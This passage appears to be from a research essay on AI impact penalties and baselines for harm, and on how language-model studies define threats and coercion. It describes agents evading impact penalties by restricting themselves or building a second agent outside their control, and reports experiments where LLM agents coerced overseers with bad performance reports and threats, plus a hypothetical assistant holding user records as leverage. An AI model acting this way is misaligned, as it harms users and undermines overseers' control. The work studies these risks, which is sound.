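Doing nothing may also be the harmful act. Suppose an agent has been delivering free water, and its actions are compared with doing nothing from the latest step onward. Doing nothing means that no water arrives, so the agent is not penalized for stopping. Any penalty for the dependence it created would have to apply to the earlier deliveries, and the agent would have to foresee that they would lead Q to neglect the well. Krakovna and colleagues noticed a related problem with a self-driving car on a winding road. If the agent driving it does nothing, the car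 crashes, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee inside the car, because the comparison is with a crash.

Another weakness of relative reachability as a protection for Q is that it measures what the agent can still bring about, not what Q can. In the version that ignores how long things take, an action that the agent can fully reverse incurs no penalty. P has leverage over Q only if P can mend the pipe, so this version might not penalize P for cutting it. A measure of Q's own options, such as London and Heidari's, would show the loss immediately.

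An agent may also be able to change the options that its own penalty depends on. A related measure, attainable utility, compares how well the agent could pursue various other goals after acting and after doing nothing. Suppose each step towards its target raises its ability to pursue some other goal from 3 to 5, so that each step incurs a penalty of 2. If the agent first shuts itself off from that other goal, its ability may be 1 whether it steps or waits. It is then penalized once for restricting itself, but not for any of the later steps. *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* explains that such an agent would put its future self in a state where some actions are in practice unavailable. P did something similar by giving away the money for the repair.

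Naiff and Goel report that if a penalty only discourages an agent from gaining abilities, the agent can also get around it by building a second agent that acts outside the first one's control. This doesn't work against penalties for losing abilities.

A designer could avoid many of these problems by comparing the agent's conduct with what it ought to have done. When a reader suggested something like this, Vika answered that the baseline describes what happens by default, so that the agent isn't penalized for events it did not cause. People usually have to supply judgements about what should happen in each environment, and this research generally tries to do without them. That aim is sensible for a robot that has to move around vases without breaking them, but it rules out the moral baseline, which handled the cut pipe case best.

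Two definitions of harm from 2022 also require a choice of baseline. *Counterfactual Harm*, by Richens and colleagues, compares an outcome with what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action. If the default at step two is to do nothing, P doesn't harm Q by selling the repair. *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, uses a default level of welfare and counts an action as harmful if taking it, rather than some alternative, caused a result below that level. If Q's default is 10 and P could have mended the pipe for free, P harms Q by selling the repair. But the travelling plumber could have worked for free too, so he also harms Q unless the default is lower in his case. A reason for lowering it would presumably have to include the fact that P cut the pipe and the plumber did not.

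### How language models are asked to recognise threats

Researchers working with language models often describe a threat in words and let a model decide whether a situation fits the description. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) does this to make threats less harmful. In its example, Bob lets an AI agent make decisions for him, and Alice says she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can give his agent a surrogate goal of caring as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money with the same chance of success, and if the agent refuses and she goes ahead, Bob loses nothing.

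The agent therefore has to respond to a threat to burn money exactly as it would to an ordinary threat. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same to carry out. They tried four methods:

1. Explain the surrogate goal to the model in a prompt.
2. Train the model further on suitable responses.
3. Ask the model in separate conversations to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into an ordinary one, and respond to the translation.
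4. Use the same three steps with a model specially trained to translate.

Further training and a three-step method matched the ordinary responses about equally well, and both did far better than a simple prompt. The three-step method also changed the model's behaviour least in other situations.

Oesterheld and colleagues describe the threatened act as harmful to Bob and as something Alice would otherwise have no interest in doing, much like a contrived threat. But in their description, Alice announces the act before she does it. Suppose she runs the advertisements first and offers a week later to take them down if Bob leaves the market. She still ran them only because she had something to gain, but she is now offering to end a harm. A surrogate goal can't undo the week of bad publicity. It could help only if Alice had a reason to start with something harmless to Bob instead of the advertisements,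 and if the detection step recognised her later offer as part of a threat. When that step finds no surrogate threat, the model responds to the original text as though it had no surrogate goal.

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, define coercion more broadly, as changing the incentives attached to another agent's options "by threatening and imposing costs". They tested for it in four simulated workplaces. In three, one agent needed a second agent to approve a request that the second had good reason to reject. In the fourth, two agents negotiated a meeting time. The first agent had tools for penalizing the other, such as filing a bad performance report. The researchers ran each pairing of models 100 times in each scenario and condition, and used language models to label the first agent's techniques.

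Coercion influenced overseers less, and less consistently, than persuasion or deception did. In the scheduling task, agents told to coerce got their preferred time in 53.5 per cent of runs, compared with 2.7 per cent for agents told to negotiate fairly. But 44.7 per cent of the coercive runs ended without a meeting, possibly in part because those conversations had a shorter limit.

This definition can capture the first half of baseline manipulation. In the approval tasks, the agent imposed a cost through its tools in 65 per cent of the coercion runs and made a conditional threat in 54 per cent. If an agent files a bad report and then offers to withdraw it in return for approval, the report counts as an imposed cost, however politely the agent words the offer. But the labels come from a record of the conversation, which might contain only an offer if the agent did the damage before the conversation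 began or if somebody else did it. The study's own baseline is how often the first agent succeeds when nobody has told it to apply pressure, not how well off the second agent would otherwise have been.

Deciding what counts as a penalty can also require a comparison. In the code review task, Anthropic's Claude models almost never made threats, but they sometimes logged a review as blocking a software release. Smith and colleagues call this a routine step that is at most ambiguously coercive. To tell whether it punishes the reviewer, we need to know whether the agent would normally have logged it. Smith and colleagues cite a forthcoming study by Karbing, Torr and Hammond on how language models reason about threats and offers.

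Other definitions depend on wording or on what the speaker controls. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiating agents, labels a message as threatening if it uses coercive language and implies bad consequences for a partner who doesn't comply. Neutral explanations and ordinary refusals don't count. The message "I can mend your pipe if you bring in my harvest" would probably not be labelled threatening, even if the speaker had cut the pipe.

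A definition in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) covers more of the farmer's situation. Under it, a model threatens a user if it projects some harm onto them by exploiting something it holds over them, such as their files or "their reliance on it". The definition could cover an assistant that took over a user's records, let the user's own copies go out of date, and then hinted that access depended on a favour. It would still apply if the user had already been without the records for a week.
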